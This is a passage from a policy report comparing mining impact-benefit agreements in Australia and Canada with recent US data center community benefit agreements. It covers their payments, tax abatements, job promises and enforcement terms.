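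Aragón's method compares changes in income, so the result is not distorted if treaty communities were already richer at the start. The estimate could still be wrong if their incomes would have grown faster without the treaties. It also measures the effect of the whole treaty, including clearer property rights, rather than the effect of a contract with one mine. Most of the gain came from employment income, and workers outside the industries directly affected by the treaties also benefited. Housing costs rose too, as they did in Abilene, but the income figures account for higher prices.

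A mine can also do harm that doesn't show up in income figures. Godfrey (2017), in a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, compared people in northern Canada who lived near a mine with people farther away who were similar in age, education, income, employment and other characteristics. Those within 10 kilometers drank about two more alcoholic drinks a week on average. Since a mine can change people's incomes and jobs, matching on income and employment may hide part of the mine's effect. The thesis measures the effect of living near a mine, so it cannot show whether a good agreement would have reduced the drinking.

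A forestry study shows a better way to test such agreements. Brink uses census data from 131 First Nations in British Columbia to study agreements under which the province shares forestry revenue. Brink tracks a well-being index that combines income, education, housing and work, and compares First Nations that signed with those that never did. Because they signed in different years, Brink can also compare those that have signed with those that have not yet done so. Researchers could do the same for mining agreements if they knew who had signed, when, and on what terms.

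### Weipa and Victor

The bauxite mine at Weipa, in northern Queensland, is one of the better examples of a community planning for the end of a mine. When the Aboriginal traditional owners signed an agreement with Rio Tinto Aluminium in 2001, they decided to put 60% of the annual payments into a long-term trust. According to O'Faircheallaigh's 2015 article, the trust must preserve its capital and reinvest all its income for 20 years. After that, 60% of the payments still go into the trust, but the owners can spend what it earns.

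If the owners received $1 million a year, they would save $600,000 and have $400,000 to spend. With a 5% annual return, the trust would hold about $19.8 million after 20 years. It could then produce about $990,000 a year without touching the capital, which is almost as much as the original payment and could continue after the mine closed. With a 3% return, the trust would hold about $16.1 million and produce about $480,000 a year.

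The people who were alive at the start bear the burden of the wait. Someone who was 65 in 2001 had to live with the mine until 85 before benefiting from the trust's income. The owners accepted this because bauxite, once mined, cannot provide for their grandchildren. Langton also praised the company's agreement in the region for producing jobs, Aboriginal-run businesses and well-managed trusts, though this is an expert's judgment, not a measurement of living standards.

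The Victor diamond mine in northern Ontario was a greater disappointment. De Beers opened it in 2008, about 90 kilometers west of Attawapiskat First Nation, whose members had voted for an agreement in 2005. The mine's revenue was about $400 million a year. As of 2015, De Beers paid Attawapiskat up to $2 million a year, or about 0.5% of revenue, the top of O'Faircheallaigh's range for the right to negotiate.

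Attawapiskat's trust fund held $13 million in 2015, which would produce $650,000 a year at a 5% return. In 2014 the community received about $1 million from the agreement, of which $545,868 went to community development and $480,000 to business relations. Residents blocked the road to the mine in 2009 and 2013, and some protesters said the mine's wealth was not reaching the community.

The mine employed about 500 people, 40% of whom identified as First Nation members, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Taking a Closer Look* (2013). About 100 came from Attawapiskat. De Beers says it has spent more than $843 million with Indigenous businesses and joint ventures since 2004, although that total does not show how much stayed in the area as wages or profit. A federal review found that government support for training started too late to make up for the community's lack of skilled workers. Mining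 ended in 2019, after only eleven years.

Victor also shows the risk of tying payments to profit. In 2013–14, Ontario's government received a diamond royalty of $226, because De Beers was still deducting the roughly $1 billion it had spent to build the mine. A community that relied on the same formula would have received almost nothing in a year when the mine sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of diamonds. The Raglan draft protected the Inuit parties from this risk by combining a profit share with fixed annual payments.

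### Do agreements replace public services and regulation?

A payment helps a community less if the government responds by spending less there. According to Levitan and Cameron, the government of the Northwest Territories began to reduce income support for welfare recipients in Indigenous communities after they signed agreements for the Ekati diamond mine. If a family received $1,000 from an agreement and lost $1,000 in income support, the mining company had in effect paid the government. After almost ten years of protest, the government allowed recipients to keep up to $1,200.

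The reductions saved the territory little money, so they do not prove that governments have replaced public spending on a large scale. Levitan and Cameron argue more broadly that agreements encourage Indigenous communities to seek from companies what the state already owes them, such as training, roads and social programs. Communities still need these services after the contract and the company's obligations end. One Indigenous negotiator told them that agreements were "a quick fix" and expected trouble when the mines closed and public services had already shrunk.

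Levitan and Cameron make a similar argument about the government's duty to consult. Lawyers, officials and Indigenous leaders told them that governments often treat a signed agreement as proof that the community was consulted and its concerns were dealt with. But a senior federal official pointed out that the government cannot rely on an agreement without knowing what it contains, and that confidentiality clauses often prevent it from finding out.

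If a mine causes an unexpected problem, the community may find that neither the regulator nor the company accepts responsibility. Environmental assessments deal mainly with the effects that experts predict. The community may look to its agreement for help, but lawyers advise companies to be careful about promising compensation for unforeseen damage.

In the 2015 article, O'Faircheallaigh replies that agreements should supplement regulation and voluntary company programs, not replace them. An agreement can be both tailored to one place and legally binding. Regulators can set minimum standards for a whole industry but may ignore local concerns. A company's voluntary program may address those concerns, but the company can cancel it when prices fall or a new chief executive arrives.

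O'Faircheallaigh also argues that governments were weakening regulation anyway, under pressure from industry and from a political belief in smaller government. Queensland cut 1,400 jobs from departments that dealt with environmental regulation, including those of 30 inspectors who checked resource projects. Canada's fisheries department reduced its regional offices from 63 to 15. Some agreements help fill these gaps by giving the community a right to go to court if regulators fail to enforce the law.

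This is a good reason for a community to negotiate its own protections, but it does not fully answer the criticism. A community with little bargaining power will struggle to win a right to inspect the mine or suspend its operations, and it may give up its right to sue or protest in return for a poor agreement. People downstream who have no agreement still depend on the regulator, and they lose protection if governments use the strong agreements as a reason to cut inspections.

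The two sides disagree partly about what governments would do without agreements. An agreement can soften the loss of a service that a government planned to cut anyway, but if the government cuts the service because of the agreement, the benefit is smaller than the payment suggests. In a 2004 paper, O'Faircheallaigh acknowledges that public agencies have reduced funding because they believed mining payments made it less necessary. American towns that host data centers can face a similar problem because many states give less school aid to districts with a larger tax base.

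## What data center agreements pay

Payments that developers call community benefits are often small compared with the tax terms in the same agreement. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the data center company QTS will pay up to $18 million into a community fund, while the city expects to return $529 million of the company's property tax. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, negotiated $20 million and gave no tax break in its agreement.

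The Federation of American Scientists compared these two agreements with eight others. The ten come from eight states, and only Lancaster's is titled a community benefits agreement. Most of the rest are development or tax agreements that also include benefits for the community. Nine of the ten deal with taxes and eight with financial contributions, but only six cover water. The ten are not a random sample. According to the federation's *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, the researchers began with blog posts and news stories, then filed public records requests for agreements they could not find online.

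The federation describes all ten as executed, but Frederick County, Maryland, never signed its agreement. Frederick County's *Community Benefit Agreement Feedback* (2026) calls it a draft, which the developer Catellus submitted on September 1. Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026) reports that County Executive Jessica Fitzwater announced it that day as a deal that "secures unprecedented investments in the community". She rejected it two weeks later after hearing residents' concerns (Gibson, 2026, *Frederick County Executive Rejected Proposed Deal With Data Center Developer*). St. Louis had also negotiated only key terms when it approved the permit for its data center, according to the City of St. Louis' *Data center permit approved*.

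### Six agreements compared

Equipment in this table means servers and other movable property, which some states tax separately from land and buildings.

| Place and developer | Payments to the community | Tax terms | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania (three site owners) | $20 million, half to a community foundation and half to a city clean energy fund | No abatement | About 150 expected at each of two campuses |
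| Cedar Rapids, Iowa (QTS) | $300,000 a year per phase for up to 20 years, at most $18 million | City rebates 70% of the added property tax and 75% of an electricity franchise fee for 20 years | At least 15 per phase |
| Festus, Missouri (CRG) | $40 million over 10 years, plus up to $5 million for a firehouse | On equipment, no tax for 5 years, 5% of the normal amount for 10 years, then 25% for 10 years; full tax on buildings | About 150 expected |
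| St. Louis, Missouri (Armory project) | $30 per square foot, about $15.75 million | Developer will not seek local abatement | At least 25 in the first year, then 100, for 20 years |
| Warrenton, Missouri (Crusoe) | About $79 million, mostly to the sheriff and emergency services over 15 years | 75% abatement on equipment for 15 years, extendable to 20; full tax on buildings | At least 70 over two phases, at an average wage of $100,000 or more |
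| Frederick County, Maryland (Catellus, rejected) | About $111 million for a school, recreation, job training, farmland and other projects | No abatement | 9,800 projected by the developer |

Some of these totals depend on events that may not happen. The draft of the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025) divides the $20 million into eight installments of $2.5 million. Four are due when the owners of two buildings obtain construction financing, and four within 30 days of those buildings opening. If the second building never goes ahead, the community receives $10 million. The $18 million in Cedar Rapids requires three phases, but QTS has committed to only two, which would bring in at most $12 million.

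Other payments depend on a tax break. Festus receives its $40 million only if the developer gets a tax abatement on equipment, and $30 million of Warrenton's total depends on Missouri approving a sales tax exemption. In both places, part of the community benefit returns some of the tax revenue the public gives up.

Companies also make gifts outside any tax or land-use agreement. Hoplamazian reports that OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave $10 million for a recreation center in the city of Saline, Michigan, near the Stargate data center. Compass Datacenters gave $15 million for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas. Such gifts can be useful, but they don't increase if the data center later grows.

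### Converting the payments to a common unit

Frederick County's offer was the largest in the table, but its project was also by far the largest. Dividing each payment by floor area makes the offers easier to compare.

| Agreement | Payment | Planned floor area, square feet | Payment per square foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | $15.75 million | 525,000 | $30 |
| Lancaster | $20 million | 2.05 million | $10 |
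| Frederick County | $111 million | 14.1 million | $8 |

At St. Louis's rate, Frederick County would have received about $423 million. Lancaster's figure is low because only the two east campus buildings trigger payments. The $20 million comes to $19 per square foot for those two, but a third building of about a million square feet on the west campus adds nothing to the total.

The offers rank differently by payment per megawatt (MW) of power. Jefferson Review's *Festus Data Center Agreement Moves to Final Vote Monday* puts the Festus project at up to 1 gigawatt (GW), so its $45 million comes to $45,000 per MW. Catellus' *Hyperscale Data Center Campus* gives 2.4 GW for the Frederick site, or about $46,000 per MW. The two offers are almost equal per MW, although Frederick's total is more than twice Festus's. Frederick's figure per MW would be somewhat higher if the planned cut in floor area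 also reduced the site's power.

QTS's payments of $300,000 a year for 20 years total $6 million per phase, but because they are spread out, they are worth about $3.7 million today at a 5% discount rate.

### Net benefit

Net benefit, N, counts what local government gives up or spends as well as what it receives:

N = P + T − A − C

P is the payments and T is the tax bill before any abatement or rebate. A is the part of that bill the community waives or gives back, and C is the public cost of serving the project, such as new roads and extra policing.

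Baranowski (2025), in *Cedar Rapids City Council approves data center agreement*, reports the city's estimates for QTS: about $1 billion in property tax over the life of the deal and a rebate of $529 million. In millions of dollars:

N = 18 + 1,000 − 529 − C = 489 − C

Local government therefore gains money from the deal unless public costs exceed $489 million. The city must extend water and sewer lines to the site and improve nearby roads, while QTS pays an estimated $16.8 million for further water and sewer work. These costs are probably far below $489 million. But N covers only public budgets, so a positive N does not mean that people living next to the site are better off.

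It also leaves out some lost revenue. Cedar Rapids will return three-quarters of the franchise fee it collects through the electric utility. In Missouri, a company that receives the state's data center sales tax exemption is also exempt from local sales tax, according to the Missouri Budget Project's *Data centers without guardrails can cost state and local governments billions*, so a town can lose revenue because of a decision it did not make.

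Lancaster's calculation looks simpler because A is zero, leaving N = 20 + T − C. The federation recommends that other communities also keep tax breaks out of their agreements. But Lancaster may have had little tax to abate. Power the Valley's *Community Benefit Agreement*, a website that proposes terms for data centers in Pennsylvania, points out that state law already exempts data center equipment from local property tax. The website estimates that a 300 MW campus would pay only $2 million to $7 million a year on its land and buildings.

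The same promise of "no abatement" is worth much more in St. Louis. *Armory Innovation Data Center Project*, a summary of the terms, projects about $432 million in public revenue over ten years, including $254.5 million from tax on equipment. A town should therefore find out what state law lets it tax before it treats "no abatement" as a concession.

### Would the developer have come without the tax break?

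The $489 million for Cedar Rapids comes from comparing the project with an empty site. If QTS would have built there without a rebate, the city gave up $529 million in exchange for $18 million, a loss of $511 million. If QTS would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the rebate cost nothing, because Cedar Rapids could not have taxed a data center in another city.

Mayor Tiffany O'Donnell took the second view, telling the council: "If Cedar Rapids doesn't compete, we lose." Nobody can observe what QTS would have done, but it is possible to work out how confident the city needed to be. Let p be the chance that the rebate decided the matter. The expected gain from offering it, in millions of dollars, is:

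p(489 − C) − (1 − p)511

With no public costs, this is positive if p is above 51%. With public costs of $100 million, p must be above 57%. The rebate was a good bet only if it was more likely than not to change the company's decision.

O'Donnell also argued that the city should consider the years after the 20 years of rebates, when she expects at least $100 million a year in property tax. Counting ten of those years would lower the threshold to about 26%. But this treats a dollar received in the 2050s as equal to one received now, and assumes the campus will still be running and worth as much. The true threshold is probably between the two figures.

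A simpler test from the federation leads to the opposite conclusion. It requires a community fund to receive at least as much as the tax abatement saves the developer, so an abatement worth $90 a year for ten years would call for at least $900. QTS's fund returns about 3 cents for each dollar of rebate, far short of the full dollar required. The test is fair if the developer would have built there without the tax break, but too strict if the tax break attracted the project.

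Some evidence suggests that incentives are not always needed. St. Louis obtained a promise that the developer would not seek local abatement. KBIA's *Montgomery County approves a tax incentive package for Google data center* (2026) reports that Google's data center in that Missouri county was already under construction when the county approved its incentives. The county expects the abatement to be worth $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion over 25 years, compared with $1.05 billion to $1.42 billion in payments in lieu of taxes. Google may have started building because it was confident of approval, so the timing does not prove that it would have built without incentives, but it does suggest that by June the county had little reason to fear losing the project.

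LeRoy, who directs the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First, writes that states lose between 52 and 91 cents of every dollar in tax breaks they give data centers. He wants companies to pay their full taxes before anyone discusses community benefits. His loss estimate mostly concerns state sales tax exemptions, so it cannot show whether a particular city's property tax rebate was a mistake.

Refusing a project can also be expensive. In *No Free Ride*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, Schmidt (2026) describes Jay, Maine, a town of about 4,600 people that lost a fifth of its tax base when its largest paper mill closed. A proposed $550 million data center there would bring more than 100 permanent jobs. Losing the project could be much worse for Jay than collecting less tax from it. This is a reason to want the data center, but the town would still need to know whether the developer required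 a tax break.

A local official told the federation that incentives are "necessary for data centers", but warned that a town can give away so much that it loses the main reason to want one. Incentives are easiest to defend when the developer has another site nearly as good, and hardest when the town has scarce power the developer needs. The federation recommends that no tax break run longer than five years without a chance to renegotiate, since the properties could become much more valuable and need fewer workers.

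Frederick County's draft agreement offered no tax break. In exchange for the $111 million, the county would have frozen its zoning and development standards on the site for eight years, with a possible extension. Catellus already had this protection on part of the property. By rejecting the deal, the county kept its freedom to change the rules for the rest, but it did not cancel the development it had already approved. The county may still get many of the same buildings without the money, unless Catellus wants the freeze enough to make a better offer.

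### What would correspond to a mining royalty?

A mining royalty pays the community more when the mine produces or earns more. A data center produces computing, which has no standard unit like a tonne of ore, so an agreement has to base payments on something easier to measure.

Suppose a 500,000-square-foot data center draws 100 MW, and ten years later the operator refits the same building to draw 200 MW. The table shows what four kinds of payment would yield if the site ran at full power all year. The rates are illustrative, except for St. Louis's $30, and the last row uses the earlier estimate of $10.5 billion in annual revenue per gigawatt.

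| Basis of payment | Rate | Before the refit | After the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | $30 per square foot, once | $15 million once | Nothing more |
| Power capacity | $10,000 per MW a year | $1 million a year | $2 million a year |
| Electricity used | $1 per megawatt-hour | $0.9 million a year | $1.8 million a year |
| Revenue | 0.1% | $1.05 million a year | $2.1 million a year |

Floor area is easy to check, and the community can receive the money early, but the payment grows only if the developer adds floor space. Cedar Rapids' agreement with QTS has a similar weakness because QTS pays by phase. The Gazette reports that each phase can include one or more data centers of 300,000 to 1.4 million square feet, so QTS could add a building within a phase without paying more. Under the city's separate deal with Google, the company pays $400,000 a year per building for 15 years, according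 to The Gazette.

A charge on power capacity rises when the site expands its grid connection, and the operator owes it even if the servers sit idle. A charge on electricity follows use, so it brings in less money in a slow year. Capacity and use are both easy to measure, but neither charge rises if the operator installs chips that do more computing with the same power.

A share of revenue comes closest to a royalty and would capture that improvement, but it is also the hardest to apply. The developer may only collect rent, while a tenant such as OpenAI earns money from users around the world and runs its models at many sites. The community would need a rule for how much of that revenue to attribute to one campus, and an auditor to check it. A share of the rent would be easier to verify, though long leases may keep rents from rising with the value of the computing.

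Property tax on equipment is another way to keep pace. In Warrenton, Crusoe expects to spend about $8.4 billion on equipment and then about $8.25 billion every six years to replace it, according to the Warren County Record (2026). Each replacement restores the value that the old servers have lost. But Warrenton's main taxing bodies will collect only 25% of the normal tax on this equipment, and Festus will collect no more than 5% for the first 15 years. If the Festus operator also replaces its equipment every six years, the first two generations of servers will be almost untaxed, as will the third until year 16.

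Frederick County had no power to tax data center equipment. Its draft would have required Catellus to support a state law granting that power, which could eventually have been worth more than the $111 million.

The closest existing equivalent to a royalty may be a tax on electricity. The Leader's *Council OKs data center agreement* reports that City Attorney Brian Malone told the Festus council its utility tax, which the agreement does not cap, would bring in $8 million a year at first and $22 million a year from 2031. Malone valued the whole deal at $1.3 billion over 25 years, of which $800 million is property taxes and payments in lieu of taxes. The utility tax accounts for most of the rest, so it should raise roughly ten times as much as the community payments.

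If the Festus site used a full gigawatt around the clock, $22 million would be about $2.50 per megawatt-hour. If the site earned revenue at OpenAI's rate per gigawatt, $22 million would be about 0.2% of that revenue, within the range O'Faircheallaigh found for mining payments under Australia's right to negotiate.

Some towns have given up much of this income. Cedar Rapids rebates most of its franchise fee, and DeKalb, Illinois, exempted its data center from half of the city's electricity tax for 20 years. A tax that the utility collects may also miss power from an on-site gas plant like the one at Abilene, so an agreement should require metering of all the electricity the site uses. Schmidt reports that Virginia's new state taxes on data centers' electricity use should raise $600 million a year, but a state tax does not guarantee any money to the towns next to the data centers.

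A community that relies entirely on a variable charge risks losing income if the site closes or runs below capacity. It could follow the Raglan agreement and combine a fixed annual payment with a variable one. For a data center, a guaranteed minimum plus a charge per megawatt-hour would be reasonably easy to administer. The main gap is that payments would not rise if the operator installed more valuable chips that used no more power. A tax on equipment would help protect the community against this.

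### Jobs promised and jobs delivered

The agreements require few jobs for the money involved. El Paso, Texas, requires 50 jobs in return for tax breaks that it values at around $110 million in the first phase alone, or $2.2 million per job. In Cedar Rapids, three phases would require 45 jobs, or nearly $12 million of rebate per job. O'Donnell expects 100 to 200 jobs once all the buildings are complete, but even 200 jobs would mean a rebate of $2.6 million per job.

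The federation describes agreements in El Paso, Warrenton and St. Louis that penalize developers for creating too few jobs, which contradicts its conclusion that none of the agreements contains binding employment requirements. In El Paso and Warrenton, the developer loses part of its tax break or owes additional payments. St. Louis charges $2,000 for each job below its minimum of 100. That is a weak incentive, since a data center that created no jobs would owe only $200,000 a year.

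It is too early to say whether most of these developers will keep their promises. Crusoe does not plan to begin installing equipment in Warrenton until spring 2027, and the St. Louis project has until the end of 2028 to become fully operational. The forecasts are also still changing. Festus approved its agreement based on an estimate of 150 jobs, which the developer has since raised to more than 200, according to The Missouri Times' *CRG unveils refined conceptual design for proposed Festus data center*.

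Job figures from operating sites are scarce, and none of those below is audited. Google says its campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, has created jobs for more than 900 people, including outside suppliers' workers in food service, maintenance and security, The Gazette reports. When Google proposed its Cedar Rapids campus, city staff expected it to employ more than 31 people, with potentially hundreds of jobs to follow. A low job requirement may therefore understate what a large campus eventually provides, but a company's own total is no substitute for payroll records that separate direct employees from contractors.

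New Albany, Ohio, says a data center campus has 200 to 250 employees, as quoted in Linn Valley's *What other communities have experienced*. Lancaster expects 300 jobs in about 2 million square feet. At that rate, Frederick's 14.1 million square feet would have about 2,100 jobs, so its figure of 9,800 ongoing jobs looks doubtful as a count of people working on the site. It may include jobs at suppliers and local businesses, which are much harder to verify.

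Employment also contributes little to public revenue. In the St. Louis projections, earnings taxes produce $1.4 million over ten years, about 0.3% of the total. New Albany therefore requires minimum annual payments from any data center that receives a partial abatement. The city says these payments make a campus with 200 to 250 workers as valuable to its budget as an office complex or factory with 2,000.

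### Local tax revenue

Tax revenue is the stronger argument for hosting a data center. Quincy, Washington, used its data center revenue to lower residents' property taxes, replace a hospital, upgrade the high school and build a public market, according to Schmidt. Quincy is a favorable example chosen by a supporter of data centers, so it may not be typical.

Most other figures are forecasts, and they vary widely. For the Frederick site, Catellus cites an analysis that projects about $215 million a year in county taxes and fees. Maryland Tech Council's *Quantum Frederick Will Support 48,000 Jobs in Frederick County Over 15-Year Period*, which promoted an earlier plan for the site, projected $41 million a year in county tax. The newer figure is about five times as large, though it includes fees and the plans may have differed in size.

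News From The States' *Google data center plan raises tax transparency questions* reports that an Amazon project in Montgomery County, Missouri, is forecast to generate between $400 million and $1.8 billion in total tax revenue. The forecast value of the tax abatement ranges from $244 million to $982 million. Both ranges are wide partly because the number of buildings Amazon will construct is uncertain. With a percentage abatement, the county cannot know when it signs how much revenue it is giving up.

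## Whether the promises can be enforced

Suppose a developer promises that local residents will fill 40% of the jobs at a new data center, and three years later they fill 10%. The town is likely to get a remedy only if it has:

1. a duty clear enough for a court to tell whether the developer has met it
2. the information to show that the developer has not
3. a party with the right to sue and the money to do so
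4. a remedy that costs the developer enough to matter
5. a contract that binds whoever owns the site by then

Mining agreements have often lacked several of these. The data center agreements signed so far protect payments better than they protect promises about jobs, noise or water.

### Gaps in mining agreements

*Implementation* (O'Faircheallaigh 2002) reviewed 20 Australian and 18 Canadian agreements for mines and other resource projects and found that most made little provision for carrying out their terms.

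| Provision | Agreements, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Resources for carrying out the agreement | 7 |
| Resources for a joint committee, beyond meeting costs | 5 |
| A penalty for missing a specific commitment | 1 |
| A formal review of the terms | 17 |
| Separate funding for that review | 0 |

The wording of the agreements was often too loose to enforce. Companies typically promised to "maximise" Indigenous employment, or to do something "as far as is practicable", without giving a number. The one agreement with a penalty required the developer to spend more on the relevant activity if it missed its goals.

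A few Canadian agreements did much better. In one from the early 1990s, the developer and the federal government together provided C$335,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, to administer the agreement. Another set up a management committee that included the company's chief executive and the chief of the First Nation. Members could not send substitutes, so the people with the power to fix problems heard about them directly.

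O'Faircheallaigh attributes the gaps partly to the way communities negotiate. A native title group with six months before arbitration will concentrate on getting an agreement at all. Its lawyers and advisers often leave for another negotiation once the parties sign, so they seldom see which clauses fail. One result was that several trusts that were supposed to manage communities' money, including one from 1997, had not begun operating by 2002.

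These counts are old, and confidentiality made a representative sample impossible. O'Faircheallaigh reports in the 2015 article that agreements have become more sophisticated about enforcement. The review is therefore more useful as a list of common mistakes than as a measure of current agreements.

### Why communities rarely sue

Communities sometimes go to court to enforce these agreements. In 2000, a native title party obtained an injunction from the New South Wales Supreme Court (apparently in *Carriage v Duke*) over a developer's alleged failure to carry out the cultural heritage terms of a gas pipeline agreement. Injunctions are especially valuable for protecting heritage because they can stop work before it destroys a site, which no later payment can restore.

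Most communities have good reasons to hold back, however. Suppose a company owes a community $200,000, and the community has a 60% chance of winning in court. A lawsuit would cost $80,000, and the community expects it to cost another $60,000 in lost business with the mine. In thousands of dollars, the expected gain from suing is:

0.6 × 200 − 80 − 60 = −20

The community would probably win, but it is better off not suing. A company that understands this has less reason to pay.

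O'Faircheallaigh knew of a Canadian community that took no action over a problem with an agreement's financial terms because several major local employers depended on contracts from the project. The fear of losing such contracts can be enough to prevent a lawsuit, even if the company could not cancel them or would not want to.

### Devices that reduce the need to sue

Some agreements in Australia and the United States require the operator to automatically pay an amount set in the contract into a trust fund if it misses its local hiring goal. The fund trains residents or starts businesses that might employ them. If the hiring figures are reliable, the parties have little to argue about, and the community does not have to accuse the operator of bad faith.

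Reliable figures are harder to get. Several recent Australian agreements require the company to give the community every environmental report and permit application when it files them with the regulator. They also provide for regular inspections by independent experts. The company pays the experts, but the community chooses them and receives their reports. Few towns or Indigenous communities could afford these experts themselves for the life of a project.

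A few mining agreements give the community the power to suspend operations. O'Faircheallaigh argues that this power makes a breach less likely even if the community never uses it. That is plausible, because a large mine loses a lot of money each week it is shut down.

A data center developer would very likely refuse the same clause, because an idle week costs a large campus even more and its customers expect continuous service. A town could ask for a narrower power, such as stopping generator testing or halting construction of the next building until the operator fixes a noise problem. Some mining agreements also require the operator to carry insurance for environmental cleanup, and a town could request similar coverage for stored diesel.

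### Two earlier American agreements

The agreement for the entertainment district beside the Staples Center arena in Los Angeles is the usual example of a CBA that a developer largely kept. The arena's developer signed it in 2001 with a coalition of more than 20 community groups, promising at least $1 million for parks, affordable housing equal to 20% of the homes it built, and a program to refer local residents for jobs. It provided the parks money and made loans to nonprofit housing developers. The results on jobs are less clear, partly because the agreement set goals for local hiring and living wages rather than requirements.

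The coalition had signed the agreement and so could enforce it. The city also included many of the terms in its own agreement with the developer, so the city could enforce those terms if the coalition ran out of money or interest.

Enforcement went worse at Atlantic Yards, a plan for a basketball arena and 16 towers in Brooklyn. The developer, Forest City Ratner, signed a community benefits agreement with eight community groups in 2005. It agreed to pay for an independent monitor of its compliance but never hired one. Some of the groups received funding from the developer, which gave them a reason not to demand a monitor.

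The arena opened in 2012, while much of the promised affordable housing remained unbuilt. In 2014, other neighborhood groups threatened a lawsuit and won a stronger commitment. The developer had to complete 2,250 affordable apartments by May 2025 or pay the state $2,000 a month for each unfinished one. At the deadline, 876 were unfinished, which meant damages of about $1.75 million a month. But the state did not start collecting. It was looking for a new developer to finish the project and had reasons to avoid a dispute.

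The 2014 commitment had a target number of apartments, a deadline and an automatic payment, and it still failed to produce the apartments on time. Someone has to be willing to collect the money, and a town that badly wants a developer to build the next phase may be as reluctant as the state was. A residents' group should therefore have the right to collect it too.

### Enforcement terms in data center agreements

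The Federation of American Scientists describes the enforcement terms of the ten agreements it compared. These six show the range:

| Agreement | What the local government can check | Main remedies | Transfer to another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster (draft) | Yearly clean energy report, limited noise tests | Letter of credit for payments, court orders for other promises | No city consent, but a buyer must accept the obligations |
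| Cedar Rapids | Yearly job and wage figures | Suspension, termination, court action, legal fees | City consent, with exceptions that include affiliates |
| El Paso | Job and completion reports, one escorted inspection a year | Smaller tax rebates or termination | Free to affiliates and future owners, on notice |
| Pima County | Yearly renewable energy certificate | Limited damages, no order to perform | Free to companies the developer creates |
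| Marysville | Financial records, kept for seven years | Loss of tax exemption, repayment of tax after a closure | Free to affiliates and buyers of the assets |
| St. Louis (key terms) | Yearly noise, electricity, waste heat and water reports | Set payments for missing jobs and tax shortfalls | Not covered |

Lancaster's payments are the best protected. The City of Lancaster's unsigned November 2025 draft requires the owners to provide a $20 million letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay when the city presents certain documents, by the time the first building receives construction financing. If an owner misses a payment and does not correct the default within ten business days of a notice, the city can collect from the bank without winning a lawsuit. That matters because each owner is a separate limited liability company, and the draft generally limits an owner's liability to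 its interest in the property.

The clean energy promise is weaker than the city's description suggests. City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* tells residents that all the buildings will use 100% clean electricity, but the draft agreement lets an owner meet this promise by buying renewable energy certificates from anywhere in the United States while drawing ordinary power from the grid. If the owner shows before opening that it has a ten-year contract, the promise counts as met for the agreement's full 20 years.

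An owner whose contract covers less than 100% can make a one-time payment instead. A second letter of credit secures these payments. It starts at $10 million and falls by $2.5 million each time a building opens with a fully clean supply. If both east campus buildings do so, $5 million remains. If the west campus then opens with a 60% clean supply, its owner owes $10 million. The draft makes the letter of credit the city's only remedy for these payments, so the city might be unable to collect the other $5 million.

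Under another clause, an owner has no obligations for its property until it closes on a construction loan and starts building. On a literal reading, an owner that built with its own cash would owe almost nothing, even though the payment clauses are clearly meant to apply to such an owner. A judge might well read the clauses together and side with the city, but the city could avoid the argument by adding a few words before signing.

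Municipal water use is easy to measure against the cap. The owners' annual report does not have to cover water, but the city should be able to check its own meters. According to The Keystone's *Lancaster residents oppose plans for new AI data centers* (2025), use above the cap also needs approval from the Susquehanna River Basin Commission, so the city is not the only body overseeing water use. The cap would not cover water from a private well.

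Noise limits are harder to enforce. Reber reports in *Data center noise won't be regulated by Lancaster city ordinances* that the city's noise ordinance does not cover industrial noise, which makes the contract residents' main local protection. The draft bars each campus from exceeding the noise level that engineers measure at nearby homes and parks before construction. The federation criticizes the lack of a decibel figure, but the baseline measurements would supply one. A more serious gap, according to Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026), is that each campus might comply on its own while their combined noise exceeds the baseline.

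Testing is the larger problem. The owners must test each campus when they complete its buildings. After that, the city can require another check only in response to a complaint it considers reasonable, and at most once every two years. If a fan starts to fail a month after a check, the neighbors could wait almost two years for the next one, unless the city pays for its own measurements. St. Louis's terms are better because they require an outside firm to report on noise every year. A town could combine that requirement with the limit in Frederick County's rejected draft, which was 55 decibels at the property line.

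If Lancaster can prove a breach, it has a strong remedy. The owners agree in the draft that money would not be an adequate substitute for keeping their promises, which makes it easier for the city to get a court order enforcing them. The city must first give the owners 30 days to fix the problem, or up to 60 if the work takes longer. But as Columbia Law School points out, a small local government may lack the staff and money to take on a large company.

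Residents cannot enforce the contract, because the draft allows only signatories to do so. A family kept awake by the data center's noise could still bring a nuisance claim, but would have to prove more than a breach of the noise limit. Illinois's proposed POWER Act could help, because a residents' coalition that signed the agreement would normally be able to sue to enforce it.

Pima County, Arizona, accepted much weaker terms. It cannot ask a court to order the developer to do what the contract requires (specific performance) or claim indirect losses. The developer promised to cool the data center with air, which is valuable in a desert. If the developer used large amounts of water instead, the county might have to prove a direct financial loss to recover anything, and harm to an aquifer is hard to value in dollars. Disputes over renewable energy go only to discussion and non-binding mediation.

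El Paso has a simpler remedy if the developer creates fewer jobs than it promised. The city can reduce the developer's tax rebates, and withholding money is much easier than collecting it. But the city had to offer a large rebate to get this power, and it loses the power when the rebates end. El Paso can also terminate the agreement, but few cities would do that over a small shortfall.

It could be years before Warrenton can penalize Crusoe for creating too few jobs. Crusoe has five years from each phase's certificate of occupancy to reach the required number of jobs, and it does not plan to install equipment until 2027. The city may not know until 2032 or later whether it can claim the penalty.

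St. Louis was less consistently strict about energy than about jobs. The developer must make "reasonable efforts" to get half its power from renewable sources within five years. If it fails, it "must endeavor" to buy renewable energy credits. Because both clauses require only effort, a developer could miss the renewable target and buy no credits without breaching either one.

If the data center in Marysville, Ohio, stops operating for more than a year, the city can recover up to all the tax it waived for that year and the two before. A lien on the property secures the debt. Lancaster's draft requires the owners to remove equipment from a closed building, but neither letter of credit covers the cost.

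Nobody knows how well most of these terms will work. Several people the federation interviewed had never heard of a data center closing. But under the consent judgment in Saline Township, Michigan, the township can ask the court to enforce its own order, whereas with an ordinary contract it would have to start a new lawsuit.

### When the developer sells

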